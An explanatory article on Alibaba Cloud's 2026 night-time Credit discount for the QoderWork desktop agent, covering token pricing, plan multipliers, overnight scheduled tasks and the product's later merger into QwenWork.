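# Alibaba Cloud's off-peak token discount for QoderWork

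## What was QoderWork, and how did it charge for AI work?

In June 2026, Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, announced a discount for QoderWork, a desktop program for office tasks. The discount was known in Chinese as 峰谷Token (Peak Valley Token). QoderWork's users paid for a monthly subscription that came with prepaid units called Credits, which they spent whenever the program called an AI model. The discount reduced the number of Credits a given task used between 22:00 and 08:00 Beijing time. Its value to a user therefore depended on how much AI computing QoderWork consumed and how Qoder, the brand behind it, converted that computing into Credits.

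### Tokens, inference and agents

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, small pieces that are often a word or part of a word. AI companies usually charge for the use of their models by the token. Each request requires inference, which means running a trained model to produce an answer. Training, which builds the model beforehand, is a separate expense. Inference for large models runs on specialised chips in data centres, and longer requests and answers take more chip time.

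Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that output tokens cost the most because the model has to generate them one at a time. Fresh input tokens cost less, and cached input tokens cost the least because the model has already processed that text and the provider can reuse the earlier work. Qwen3.7-Max was one of the two models that the discount first covered. Software developers who bought access to it directly paid $2.50 per million input tokens, $0.25 per million cached tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, according to the article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

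An agent is an AI program that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using files and other software, whereas a chatbot answers a message and stops. At each step, the agent sends the model the whole record of the task so far, and the model returns the next action, such as opening a spreadsheet or running a search. The agent carries out that action, adds the result to the record, and repeats the process.

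Agents are expensive because the model re-reads the whole record at every step. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and so on up to 200,000 at the last, for a total of 10.1 million. Of these, 9.9 million are tokens it had already read. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the total. At the Qwen3.7-Max prices, with perfect caching and excluding the model's output, the re-reading costs about $2.48 and the new material $0.50. Without caching, the re-reading alone would cost almost $25.

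Bai and colleagues ran a coding agent with eight different models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, the agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens per problem as a conversation of several rounds about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Input tokens made up most of the cost even with caching. Part of the gap comes from the tasks, since fixing a bug in a real codebase is a bigger job than discussing one. The study also didn't cover office work, so the ratios are only a rough guide for a program like QoderWork. The cause should still apply, because any agent that reads files and feeds the results back to a model builds up the same kind of record.

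Agents can also work for a very long time. *Qwen3.7*, Alibaba Cloud's May 2026 announcement of Qwen3.7-Max, reports a test run by Alibaba itself in which the model worked on one programming problem for about 35 hours and called on other software 1,158 times. Nobody sits and waits for a job that long, so a user may be willing to let it run at night.

### QoderWork and the other Qoder products

Qoder began as a tool for programmers. Alibaba launched it on 21 August 2025 as a platform where AI agents write software, either step by step with a developer or, in a mode called Quest, by turning a written specification into tested code (Alibaba, 2025). By mid-2026 the Qoder family had grown to include a desktop code editor, a command-line version, a plugin for the JetBrains programming tools, a mobile app and QoderWake, which Alibaba Cloud markets as "always-on AI employees".

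QoderWork was the product in the family for people who do not program. Qoder released it to invited users on 30 January 2026, a little over two weeks after the American AI company Anthropic launched a similar product (Qoder, 2026). *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's product as a general-purpose agent for the files on a user's computer. QoderWork opened to everyone on Mac and Windows on 3 March, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba fully opens desktop AI agent QoderWork to boost workplace productivity* (2026).

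A user typed a request in ordinary language, and QoderWork planned and carried out the steps. At the launch, Qoder gave the example of an Excel sales file, from which the agent would identify the best-selling products and declining regions, draw charts, and produce a written report and a presentation. According to Qoder's product guide, it could also fill in forms on websites, operate other desktop programs, and run tasks on a schedule, which was useful for a night-time discount.

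CnTechPost reported in March that QoderWork executed everything locally and uploaded no data to the cloud. However, according to Qoder's own documentation, only file operations ran on the user's machine. Qoder told users in June 2026 that the text the AI needed for a task went to the company providing the language model. So inference ran on remote computers, and Credits paid for that computing.

Qoder is an Alibaba Cloud brand. It issues press releases from Singapore in its own name, while Alibaba Cloud sells the products to businesses through its marketplace. The service has two separate versions. The international one is on Qoder's own site and charges in US dollars. The Chinese one, Qoder CN, charges in yuan and grew out of Tongyi Lingma, an older coding assistant that was renamed on 20 May 2026, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Billing*. The Chinese version of the desktop agent was called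 QoderWork CN. From 20 June, days before the discount, individual subscribers in China could spend the same Credits in QoderWork CN and in the coding products. The international version already had a shared pool of Credits.

Alibaba Cloud's *Credits* warns that Credits from the two versions are neither equivalent nor interchangeable. Alibaba Cloud also sells a separate product, the Token Plan, in units called Credits. Alibaba Cloud's *Token Plan overview* describes it as a subscription to AI models for use in other companies' tools. The Token Plan is unrelated to Peak Valley Token.

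The number of QoderWork users is not public. A figure of 5 million circulated when the discount came out, and DoNews' *阿里云推“峰谷 Token* (2026) attributed it to QoderWork alone, but that page carries a notice that an AI model generated its text. In its press release of 2 July, however, Qoder (2026) said that Qoder as a whole had served "more than 5 million users" since August 2025. CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches Qoder 1.0 to automate software development with AI agents* (2026) shows that Alibaba had used the same figure for the whole platform in May. The count is cumulative, so it may include people who tried a Qoder product once and left. By November 2026, Qoder no longer listed QoderWork among the products eligible for its off-peak discounts.

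### Plans, Credits and multipliers

Qoder's *Pricing* lists the international plans in force in July 2026, and Qoder's *Pricing Update* gives the price for teams. The figures in the last column below were calculated by division.

| Plan | Price | Credits | Price per Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 a month | 2,000 a month | 1.0 cent |
| Pro+ | $60 a month | 6,000 a month | 1.0 cent |
| Ultra | $200 a month | 20,000 a month | 1.0 cent |
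| Teams | $40 per seat a month | 3,000 per seat a month | 1.3 cents |
| Credit Pack (one-off top-up) | $20 | 1,500 | 1.3 cents |

A Credit cost one cent on every individual plan, so heavy users got no bulk discount. Unused plan Credits expired at the end of the billing month. A subscriber who ran out could buy a Credit Pack, move to a bigger plan, or use basic models with a daily limit. New users received 300 Credits for a two-week trial. From September 2025 until 30 April 2026, Qoder sold the individual plans at half price. A Pro subscriber who had been paying $10 a month then went up to $20 at the next monthly renewal, less than two months before the night rate began.

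In China, the Pro plan cost 59 yuan a month for 2,000 Credits, and the Pro+ plan cost 169 yuan. Alibaba Cloud's July price list included 60,000 Credits with Pro+, which looks like a misprint because each Credit would have cost about a tenth as much as on Pro. The December version, *Billing Description*, lists 6,000. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the Chinese Pro plan cost a little over $8, well under half the international price for the same number of Credits. But Chinese and international Credits are not equivalent, so the lower price does not show that AI work was cheaper in China.

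The number of Credits a task used depended on the model. In July 2026 QoderWork offered three general settings (Standard, Advanced and Premium) and two named models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen3.7-Max, the flagship, was a text-only model that Alibaba built for long agent tasks. Qwen3.7-Plus, whose launch The Standard reported in early June, handled both images and text. Qoder's *Model Selection* recommended it for frequent, cost-sensitive work.

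Each model had a multiplier, a factor that set how many Credits it used for a piece of work. The standard multipliers were 0.5x for Qwen3.7-Max and 0.1x for Qwen3.7-Plus. The arithmetic is easiest to see in an example from November 2026, in which Qoder showed one sample task using 3 Credits at 0.3x, 6 Credits at 0.6x and 20 Credits at 2x. All three fit a single rule:

Credits spent = base charge × multiplier

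with a base charge of 10 Credits. By the same rule Qwen3.7-Max would use 5 Credits for that task and Qwen3.7-Plus would use 1, or five cents and one cent on an individual international plan. Peak Valley Token worked by lowering the multiplier during the night hours and left the rest of the sum alone.

Qoder calls the factor a "reference multiplier". It applies to a base charge that grows with the number of tokens the chosen model uses, so the multiplier alone doesn't determine what a task costs. Bai and colleagues found that two of their eight models used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 did on identical problems. Even with the same model and the same problem, the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. A model with a low multiplier can therefore lose some of its price advantage by using more tokens.

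Qoder's documents do not say how many tokens a Credit buys. Qoder's *Credits* says that the charge depends on the model and the total number of input and output tokens, but gives only typical amounts from past use: about 3 or 4 Credits for a question in the code editor, 7 to 12 for a request to the agent there, and around 50 for an agent request in the main Qoder application. For QoderWork, Alibaba Cloud estimated in spring 2026 that a quick job such as meeting notes would take 5 to 10 Credits, an investor presentation 15 to 30, and a full market analysis 40 to 80. A Pro subscriber could therefore expect between 25 and 50 market analyses a month, at 40 to 80 cents each. Qoder also does not say whether cached tokens count for less than fresh ones, which could change an agent's bill several-fold because agents use most of their tokens on re-reading.

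Subscribers could therefore calculate the percentage they saved at night for the same model and number of tokens, but they could not compare the price per token with what Alibaba Cloud charged developers for direct access to Qwen3.7-Max. Qoder's guide advised running a complete workflow once to see how many Credits it used, especially before scheduling it.

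## What did Alibaba announce in June 2026, and how did the discount work?

The Peak Valley Token discount began on the evening of 23 June 2026. Between 22:00 and 08:00 Beijing time, subscribers spent a fifth of the standard number of Credits for the same work with Qwen3.7-Max, and two-fifths with Qwen3.7-Plus. Alibaba Cloud suggested that people give long jobs to an agent before going to bed and check the results in the morning.

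### The launch and the notices

Three Chinese news outlets reported the launch within an hour of each other around midday on 24 June. Wallstreetcn's *阿里QoderWork推“峰谷Token* dates it to the evening of 23 June. iFeng's *阿里云QoderWork推“峰谷Token”夜间折扣，Qwen3.7-Max低至2折* (2026) dates it to 24 June, but Qoder's own rules page lists 23 June as the start date, so iFeng probably gave the date of its own report.

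Yicai's *阿里云：QoderWork推出“峰谷Token” 错峰使用Qwen3.7低至2折* (2026) has the fullest version of the notice, which it attributes to Alibaba Cloud. The notice gives the hours, the size of the discount and some of the products. It also describes the overnight routine and puts the cost at 20% to 40% of the Credits the work would take by day. The other two items repeat much of the same wording, so all three effectively come from one source, the company.

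Qoder followed with an English press release on 2 July, nine days after the discount had started, in which it wrote that it had "today introduced" off-peak pricing. Qoder added the exact multipliers, the eligible plans and the hours in UTC, which is eight hours behind Beijing time. Dingyu, Qoder's founder, said that "the cost of a task now depends on when it runs". Alibaba Cloud also announced a night rate that day for Meoo, a website where users build apps with AI. According to Wallstreetcn's *秒悟Meoo上线Night Plan*, the night rate covered the same two models at the same hours.

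Paying subscribers could already use Qwen3.7-Max at half the standard rate from 26 May until the end of 22 June, Singapore time (the same as Beijing time), the day before the night discount launched, according to Qoder's *Qwen3.7-Max at Half Price*. On 25 June, two days into the night discount, Qoder halved the rate for regular hours again. People who used Max only during regular hours therefore paid 0.25x until 22 June, 0.5x for about two days, and 0.25x after that.

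For people who used it at night, the rate fell 60%, from 0.25x to 0.1x. Qoder advertised an 80% cut by comparing the night rate with the standard 0.5x rate, which paying subscribers had not been charged since the sale began in May.

### The June rules

The off-peak hours ran from 14:00 to 00:00 UTC, ten hours a day. Qoder made no exception for weekends and public holidays, so a Sunday afternoon in Beijing counted as regular hours.

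The discount applied only to the two Qwen models, and users had to select one of them by name in QoderWork's model menu. It did not cover the program's three general settings, so anyone using one of those paid the usual rate all night.

The discount covered other Qoder products from the start, although the Chinese headlines put QoderWork first. In the July press release, Qoder listed seven products: Qoder Desktop, QoderWork, the JetBrains plugin, the command-line version, QoderWake, Qoder Cloud Agents (agents that run on Qoder's servers), and the mobile and web app. The eligible plans were Pro, Pro+, Ultra, Teams and the Pro trial for new users. People on the free plan got no discount once their trial had ended or they had used up its Credits.

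The offer very likely covered both the Chinese and the international versions of Qoder, though neither the Chinese news items nor the English release states this outright. Alibaba Cloud announced it to Chinese users in Chinese, and Qoder's own release was for the international market. When Qoder offered a night rate on its next Qwen model in July, at the same hours, it wrote that both versions were included.

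Users received the discount automatically, without a code or form, once they updated the program and started work with one of the two models. Qoder promised the same model at night, with the same reasoning and context length (the amount of text the model can take into account at once). It made no promise about speed, though Alibaba Cloud told Meoo users that the night rate would not affect response times.

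The press release gave no end date for the discount. The terms allow Qoder to change or stop it at any time, and Qoder did both within months.

### What the discount was worth

Chinese retailers state a discount as the share of the price that the customer still pays, in tenths. So 2折 means 80% off, not 20%, and 4折 means 60% off. The headline phrase 低至2折 means "as low as 20% of the price", and only Qwen3.7-Max was discounted that much. In the Meoo notice, Alibaba Cloud listed 2折 for Max and 4折 for Plus.

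The name Peak Valley Token is also misleading because Qoder's subscribers did not buy tokens, and the offer did not set a price for them. The offer changed the multiplier, while the monthly fee stayed the same and a given task used the same number of tokens at any hour. It covered only Qoder's own products, so developers who paid Alibaba Cloud by the token for direct access to Qwen3.7-Max did not benefit.

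The multipliers in the table come from Qoder. The last two columns were calculated for a task with a base charge of 100 Credits, at the international individual plans' price of one cent per Credit.

| Model and hours | Multiplier | Credits used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, standard rate | 0.5x | 50 | 50 cents |
| Qwen3.7-Max, regular hours from 25 June | 0.25x | 25 | 25 cents |
| Qwen3.7-Max, off-peak hours | 0.1x | 10 | 10 cents |
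| Qwen3.7-Plus, regular hours | 0.1x | 10 | 10 cents |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, off-peak hours | 0.04x | 4 | 4 cents |

Alibaba Cloud's claim that night work used 20% to 40% of the daytime Credits was correct on 24 June, when Yicai reported it. Max used 10 Credits at night and 50 by day, while Plus used 4 and 10. A day later, Max's daytime rate was down to 25 Credits, so both models used 40% of their daytime rate at night.

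Max at night also had the same multiplier as Plus during the day. A user who wanted to spend 10 Credits on the task instead of 50 could wait until 22:00, or switch to Plus and start at once. Waiting made sense only if the task needed the stronger model, or if Plus would have used many more tokens to finish it.

A Pro subscriber's 2,000 monthly Credits covered tasks with a total base charge of 4,000 Credits on Max at the standard rate, or 20,000 at the night rate. In the spring, Alibaba Cloud estimated that a full market analysis would take 40 to 80 Credits. If that estimate assumed Max at its standard rate, the same analysis would take 8 to 16 Credits at night, and the monthly allowance would cover at least 125 analyses instead of at least 25.

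Few people need 125 market analyses a month, and the discount gave no refunds. Credits spent at night still came out of the monthly allowance, and unused Credits expired at the end of the month. A Pro subscriber who normally used 1,200 of the 2,000 Credits would have paid $20 with or without the night rate. The discount helped only those who would otherwise have run out of Credits. For them, the 40 Credits saved on the task in the table were worth about 53 cents, because Credits cost a third more in a top-up pack than in a plan.

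Users may also have saved less than advertised on some jobs. An agent may pass part of its work to helper agents that run on other models. In the terms for its July offer on the next Qwen model, Qoder warned that it billed some of those calls at regular rates and listed them separately in the user's Credits record. If the same applied in June, and a fifth of a night job on Max went to helpers at 0.5x, the job would cost 18 Credits instead of 10.

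### Jobs that ran across 22:00

An agent can work for hours, so a job might well start in regular hours and finish in off-peak hours. Qoder's rules page has no explicit rule for that case. Qoder tells users there to make requests during the discounted window, but it uses "request" in two ways. Sometimes it means the instruction a person types, and Qoder explains that one instruction to an agent often leads to several model calls. Elsewhere it means just one of those calls.

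Qoder most likely sets the rate by the time of each call, so in a job that runs past 22:00, the earlier calls would cost the day rate and the later ones the night rate. It deducts Credits only when a call to the model succeeds, which means it has to track usage call by call. Alibaba Cloud applies the same rule to the Chinese version. In the press release, Qoder also told developers that by running agents through the window they would pay the lowest rate "for most of the compute", which fits a job billed in parts. It is unclear how Qoder would bill a call in progress at 22:00, but a single call is a small part of a long job.

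A job with a base charge of 100 Credits, half incurred before 22:00 and half after, would cost 30 Credits on Max at the launch rates, with 25 for the first half and 5 for the second.

However, half of an agent's steps don't account for half of the charge, because later steps use more tokens. In the earlier 100-step example, the first 50 steps account for only about a quarter of the tokens that the model reads. If the base charge rose in line with those tokens, a job halfway through its steps at 22:00 would cost 12.5 Credits before the hour and 7.5 after it, for a total of 20. A job halfway through at 08:00 would cost 2.5 Credits at the night rate and 37.5 at the day rate, for a total of 40. Running past 08:00 was therefore more expensive than starting before 22:00. The half-price day rate from 25 June would reduce the two totals to about 14 and 21 Credits. The gap would also be smaller if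 Qoder charged less for text that the model had already processed, but Qoder has not disclosed whether it does.

### The same hours in other cities

Qoder fixed the window in UTC, so its local time varied by region. It published local times for the summer and told users to go by UTC when the clocks changed. The winter times below follow from that rule. The last column shows how much of a 09:00 to 17:00 working day fell inside the window.

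| City | Off-peak hours, summer | Off-peak hours, winter | Working hours at the night rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 22:00–08:00 | 22:00–08:00 | None |
| London | 15:00–01:00 | 14:00–00:00 | 2 in summer, 3 in winter |
| New York | 10:00–20:00 | 09:00–19:00 | 7 in summer, 8 in winter |
| San Francisco | 07:00–17:00 | 06:00–16:00 | 8 in summer, 7 in winter |

The discount window stayed at the same local time in China, which does not change its clocks. It moved an hour earlier when summer time ended in Britain on 25 October 2026 and in the United States on 1 November. A regular job scheduled near the end of the window could therefore lose the discount. For example, a daily task set for 19:30 in New York would get the discount all summer but miss it by half an hour in winter.

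An office worker in San Francisco could use the night rate all day without changing their habits, and Qoder advertised this in the press release. To get the same rate, an office worker in Beijing needed tasks that could run unattended overnight. Alibaba may or may not have chosen the hours with American customers in mind, but the overnight routine in the Chinese notice was plainly written for people in China.

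### Leaving a task to run overnight

According to the notice, a user could either set up a scheduled task during the day or send the agent a long job just before going to bed. In both cases the agent would do the whole job at night, and the user would check the result in the morning.

Qoder's *Scheduled Tasks*, the guide to this feature in QoderWork, describes a job that runs every Monday at 10:00. The agent searches for news of three rival coding tools, checks their websites, sorts what it finds, compares it with the previous week's report, and saves a new report to a folder. In Beijing, 10:00 falls in regular hours, as do all the other clock times in the guide's examples, which run from 08:00 to 18:00. To get the discount, a user in Beijing would have to move the job to a time such as 02:00.

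Users could describe a job and its timing in a sentence or two of ordinary conversation, and QoderWork would schedule it. They could also fill in a form with the task's name, timing, instructions, working folder and model. A task could run once, at a fixed interval, or every hour, day, week or month. In the Chinese version, Alibaba Cloud listed scheduled tasks among the features of the paid Pro plan.

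At 02:00 QoderWork would open a new conversation, carry out the instructions and save the results. In the morning the user would find that conversation in the sidebar, read what the agent had done, and ask for any changes. Changes requested after 08:00 cost the day rate.

The night rate began at 22:00 Beijing time, so users could wait until then to send a job, or set a one-time schedule if they went to bed earlier. Qoder gives an example of such a schedule for its coding program, in which a developer asks the agent to write tests at 10 PM for the code changed that day.

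The most basic obstacle was a sleeping computer, because the program that started the task and sent each request to the model ran on the user's own machine. If the Mac was asleep or switched off at 02:00, QoderWork marked the task as missed and did not retry it. The user could start it by hand in the morning, but after 08:00 on Max it would cost five times as much at the launch rates, or two and a half times as much from 25 June. QoderWork had a setting called Keep System Awake to stop the computer from sleeping. Qoder's instructions for a later app recommend the setting to avoid both missed and interrupted sessions.

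The agent might also stop to ask for permission. Qoder assured QoderWork's users that it would have no access without their explicit authorization. That protection is sensible during the day, but at 02:00 nobody is there to click "allow". Qoder's scheduling guide for QoderWork does not cover this case. Qoder says its Cloud Agents pause at any action marked "ask" until a person approves it. According to Qoder's *Access Permissions*, which describes the later Qoder app, the agent asks by default before it goes on the internet, runs most commands or changes files outside its folder. The competitor report needs the internet from its first step, so under those settings the agent could wait all night for approval and then do nearly all of the work at the day rate.

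Users of that app could choose Full access instead, which would stop the agent from asking but also let it delete files and run any command unsupervised. Qoder advises against this for untrusted web content unless it is necessary and someone is monitoring the work, which rules out most overnight web research. On a middle setting, the agent asks only when Qoder detects a possible risk, so it is less likely to stall overnight but still could.

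Similarly, QoderWork could use sites on which the user had an account only if Chrome was running and the user was still logged in. If the login had expired, the agent would stop at the login page.

An early mistake could waste more than a stalled task did. Qoder's guide gives as examples a vague instruction and a spreadsheet in which someone has renamed a column. During the day, a user might notice within a minute that the agent was reading the wrong figures, but at night it could build an entire report on them. Qoder didn't charge for failed calls to the model, but it did charge for successful calls, including those that produced a wrong answer. The run history was little help in catching such mistakes, because "Success" meant only that the task had run and completed normally.

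Qoder recommended a trial run by hand, which could catch such mistakes. The trial was worthwhile for a weekly report. If the base charge was 100 Credits on Max, a daytime trial and two night runs came to 70 Credits at the launch rates, compared with 100 for two daytime runs. For a job that a user needed only once, a full daytime trial would already complete the work, leaving nothing to run at night. A trial on a small sample of the files would have used fewer Credits and still caught a renamed column.

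Finally, Qoder set no time limit on a scheduled task, but the user's Credits could run out. Qoder warns in its rules for Cloud Agents that a task may not start or continue if the balance is too low. It did not specify whether a QoderWork task would also stop or would continue with the free basic models. The night rate made running out less likely, because each Credit lasted five times as long on Max as at the standard rate. But a long job started near the end of the billing month could still use up the balance before morning.

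## What became of the discount and of QoderWork after June?

By December 2026, Qoder had stopped discounting both models that Peak Valley Token covered at launch, and Alibaba Cloud had set a closing date for QoderWork. The off-peak hours were still 22:00 to 08:00 Beijing time for most users, but the lower rates now applied to newer models.

### The discounts by date

The multipliers and dates below come from Qoder's rules and offers, converted to Beijing time. "Day" means 08:00 to 22:00 and "night" means 22:00 to 08:00. The last column, calculated from the multipliers, gives the share of Credits a user saved by waiting until night, with the same model and number of tokens.

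| Model or tier | Dates in 2026 | Day | Night | Saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26 May–22 June | 0.25x | 0.25x | Nothing |
| | 23–25 June | 0.5x | 0.1x | 80% |
| | 25 June–3 August | 0.25x | 0.1x | 60% |
| | 3 August–30 September | 0.5x | 0.1x | 80% |
| | From 30 September | 0.5x | 0.5x | Nothing |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 23 June–22 October | 0.1x | 0.04x | 60% |
| | From 22 October | 0.1x | 0.1x | Nothing |
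| GLM-5.2 | 14 July–26 August | 0.6x | Below 0.6x | Unknown |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 19 July–3 August | 0.05x | 0.01x | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August–4 September | 0.5x | 0.25x | 50% |
| | From 4 September | 0.5x | 0.2x | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 18 September–6 November | Free | Free | Nothing |
| | From 7 November | 0.1x | 0.04x | 60% |
| Ultimate tier | 14–31 October | 2x | 0.4x | 80% |
| | 31 October–6 November | 2x | 2x | Nothing |
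| | 7–30 November | 2x | 0.4x | 80% |

The night rate for Qwen3.7-Max stayed at 0.1x for 99 nights, but the saving from waiting dropped from 80% to 60% and later returned to 80% because Qoder changed the daytime rate. On a job with a base charge of 100 Credits, waiting saved 40 Credits on the first two nights and 15 Credits, or 15 cents on an individual plan, on the next 39. The saving returned to 40 Credits for the remaining 58 nights when the daytime rate went back to 0.5x on 3 August. Qoder ended the discount at 22:00 on 30 September, when the next discounted night would have begun, and the same job then cost 50 Credits at any hour.

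Many users had paid nothing for the model just before the night rate began. When Qoder started the half-price sale on 26 May, it gave newly registered users 100 free calls a day. According to Qoder's *Qwen3.7-Max* (2026), every user, including those on the free plan, got 200 free calls a day from 1 to 22 June. In Qoder's example, a report on three competitors takes four calls. Qoder later estimated that 800 calls to the next Qwen flagship would cover about 80 tasks, so 200 calls might have covered about 20 tasks a day. For users who stayed within the free limit, the price of night work on Qwen3.7-Max rose from zero to 0.1x on 23 June.

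### The newer models

On 14 July, Qoder added a night rate for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai and the only one from outside Alibaba that Qoder named in the scheme. In November, Qoder still listed the discount's dates but not its size. The discount ended at midnight Beijing time, two hours into the off-peak window. If Qoder set the rate call by call, the rate for a job running past midnight that night would have risen to 0.6x partway through.

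The biggest price cut came five days after GLM-5.2 joined. On 19 July Qoder (2026) introduced Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, an early version of Alibaba's next flagship, at 0.05x by day and 0.01x at night. A job with a base charge of 100 Credits cost 5 Credits in the afternoon and 1 Credit after 22:00. Waiting still saved 80%, but on this job that was only four cents. The new model also cost half as much by day as Qwen3.7-Max did at night, so for two weeks users had little reason to wait for the older model's night rate.

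On 3 August, Qoder replaced the preview of Qwen3.8-Max with the finished model and raised the daytime multiplier tenfold to 0.5x and the night multiplier 25-fold to 0.25x (Qoder, 2026). It softened the increase with free calls. New users and recent subscribers on individual plans could claim 800, and anyone who bought a plan or a Credit pack during the offer could claim another 2,000. The calls worked at any hour until the end of September, so people who had them saved nothing by waiting until 22:00. Qoder stopped giving them out at the end of 3 September and lowered the night rate to 0.2x the next evening.

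The smaller Qwen3.8-Flash was free before it had a night rate. *Qoder福利* (2026), an item on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the original free period as 18 to 30 September. Qoder later extended it to the end of 6 November, after which the model cost 0.1x by day and 0.04x at night.

Qoder also gave away Credits that users could spend at any time of day. For five days from 27 August, individual users could claim 500 Credits a day for use on Qwen models. The total of 2,500 was more than a month's allowance on the Pro plan. From 18 September, individual users could also collect 100 Credits a day, or 3,000 over 30 days, by opening the desktop program. IT之家 reported that this offer had no end date. By comparison, running a job with a base charge of 100 Credits on Qwen3.8-Max at night instead of by day saved 30 Credits.

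In October Qoder applied the night rate to one of its general settings for the first time. The setting, Ultimate, had a standard multiplier of 2x, four times that of Qwen3.8-Max. At night the multiplier fell to 0.4x, lower than Qwen3.8-Max's daytime multiplier. A job with a base charge of 100 Credits then cost 40 Credits instead of 200, a saving of $1.60 on an individual plan. This was the largest saving on a job of that size among the discounts in the table with a known rate.

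### Service Accounts and Meoo

Most Qoder users had ten off-peak hours a day, but Service Accounts had six. According to Qoder, the Service Account window ran from 17:00 to 23:00 UTC (01:00 to 07:00 in Beijing), and the same models and multipliers applied.

Qoder's *lite model tier retirement notice* (2026) excludes service accounts from an offer that made a basic tier called Efficient free for paying users. Qoder bills these accounts on separate terms. It appears to use "service account" in the usual computing sense of an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. A company might use one to have a server call an AI agent every night without any employee logging in.

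Service Accounts had a narrower discount window than personal plans. A task scheduled for 23:00 in Beijing got the night rate on a personal plan, but on a Service Account it had to run at 01:00 or later. Qoder has given no reason for the difference. Automated jobs are easy to shift by a few hours, so Qoder may have been able to move this work into a shorter period without losing much of it. In San Francisco, the narrower window still fell during office hours, from 10:00 to 16:00 in summer and 09:00 to 15:00 in winter.

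On 2 July, Alibaba Cloud launched a Night Plan for Meoo, its app-building website, and advertised the same discounts on the same two Qwen models. Yicai reported that users got the discounted rate automatically when they chose one of those models and started a conversation on the website between 22:00 and 08:00. People working at their computers late in the evening could therefore use the plan, as could those who left an agent running.

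### QoderWork's merger into QwenWork

QoderWork was doing well when the discount began. In mid-June Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told the QoderWork team that the program ranked first among the group's AI tools in daily users, weekly users and tokens used, according to *新Qoder“不止于编程”，阿里AI办公赛马又起*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体). The article also cites an estimate by the research firm Analysys that QoderWork had about 7.88 million visits in June. Wukong, a rival product from another part of Alibaba, had about 1.31 million.

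On 2 July, Alibaba confirmed that it would merge QoderWork with Wukong and a third product, MuleRun. The same day, Qoder published the English press release that listed QoderWork among the products with a night rate.

Both other products overlapped with QoderWork. DoNews' *AI办公，阿里得靠“千问办公”换个打法* (2026) describes Wukong as a work platform tied to DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace messaging and collaboration app. Wukong could use a company's DingTalk accounts and permissions to work on the company's documents, meetings and spreadsheets. MuleRun ran agents for non-technical users who wanted to hand over repetitive work, and had business users in 43 countries and regions.

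Alibaba named the combined product 千问办公 (Qianwen Office), or QwenWork in English. It chose Chen Yusen, the founder of MuleRun and head of DingTalk since June, to run it. QoderWork and more than ten of its staff moved from the Qoder team to Chen's. 钛媒体 argues that Alibaba chose Chen because DingTalk brought millions of business customers and a large sales network, even though QoderWork had better usage figures. Early test versions of QwenWork ran on MuleRun's software, but the developers then rebuilt the product on QoderWork's.

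QwenWork opened for public testing in China on 3 August. Alibaba (2026) offered it as a website and a desktop program, with an international edition to follow. Users paid by subscription and Credits and could choose among four levels of model. The cheapest level was free for subscribers for a limited time.

Meanwhile, Qoder began to leave QoderWork out of its new offers. Qoder did not include it in the night rate for Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, introduced on 19 July, less than four weeks after QoderWork had led the Chinese headlines about the discount. QoderWork was also missing from the list for Qwen3.8-Max in August and from the general rules in November. Development also seems to have slowed. At the end of August, the newest version in the release notes from Qoder (2026) was a set of minor fixes dated 15 July.

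It is unclear whether QoderWork's users kept the June night rates all summer. Qoder ended the night rates for everyone on 30 September for Qwen3.7-Max and on 22 October for Qwen3.7-Plus.

### The closure notice and the two ways out

On 8 September Alibaba Cloud announced that it would wind QoderWork down and close it on 5 September 2027. According to DoNews' *Qoder背后，阿里云的应用难题* (2026), Alibaba Cloud's notice recommended one of two replacements, depending on the user's work.

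It directed people in software development, testing, design and product management to Qoder's desktop program. They could keep their account and plan, and import their task records, skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of work) and the agent's memory. Companies could also carry over their permissions and settings.

Alibaba Cloud recommended QwenWork for documents, data analysis, research and web pages. Users could import their conversations, skills and scheduled tasks into its desktop version, but they had to register again because the accounts were separate. Credits did not transfer, and users had to claim a refund for the rest of their old plan and buy a new one. Companies had to move their data separately. *办公AI江湖* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), gives QwenWork's individual list price as 98 yuan. Qoder's Chinese Pro plan cost 59 yuan a month in July,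 but the two products' Credits are not comparable.

Office workers did not have to follow the recommendation. On 27 August, less than two weeks before the notice, Qoder had released a new desktop program with a "general" mode beside its coding mode. It could read local files, operate a browser and produce documents and spreadsheets, much as QoderWork did. Ten days after the notice, Qoder added website building and direct editing of PowerPoint files. 钛媒体 reported that QoderWork users complained that their questions about their paid plans and the move had gone unanswered. In early September, people could still download and register for QoderWork on both the Chinese and international sites.

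The choice was awkward for people who ran jobs overnight. If they moved to Qoder, they kept their subscription and could use its night rates on the newer models. But DoNews does not list scheduled tasks among what Qoder could import, so they may have had to recreate them. QwenWork could import the schedules, and Alibaba promoted QwenWork's "always-on agents" for keeping projects moving across time zones.

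QwenWork probably had no night rate. Alibaba did not mention one at the launch, and neither did 虎嗅 or 钛媒体 in their September articles on the product.

QwenWork still grew quickly. Alibaba reported more than 30 million users after a month, but 虎嗅 points out that this counted registrations and that people could open the product directly from DingTalk. Later figures measured actual use. 徐 and 周 (2026) report in *千问办公多端月活第一背后* that the research firm QuestMobile counted 193 million monthly users of office AI agents in China in October. QwenWork ranked first when QuestMobile combined its users across devices.

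### Prices in December 2026

Qoder's early-November rules kept the night rates for Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-Flash, with no announced end date. The discount on Ultimate was due to end at 08:00 Beijing time on 30 November, which would leave the tier at 2x all day in December. Qoder had restarted that discount once before, after a week's break.

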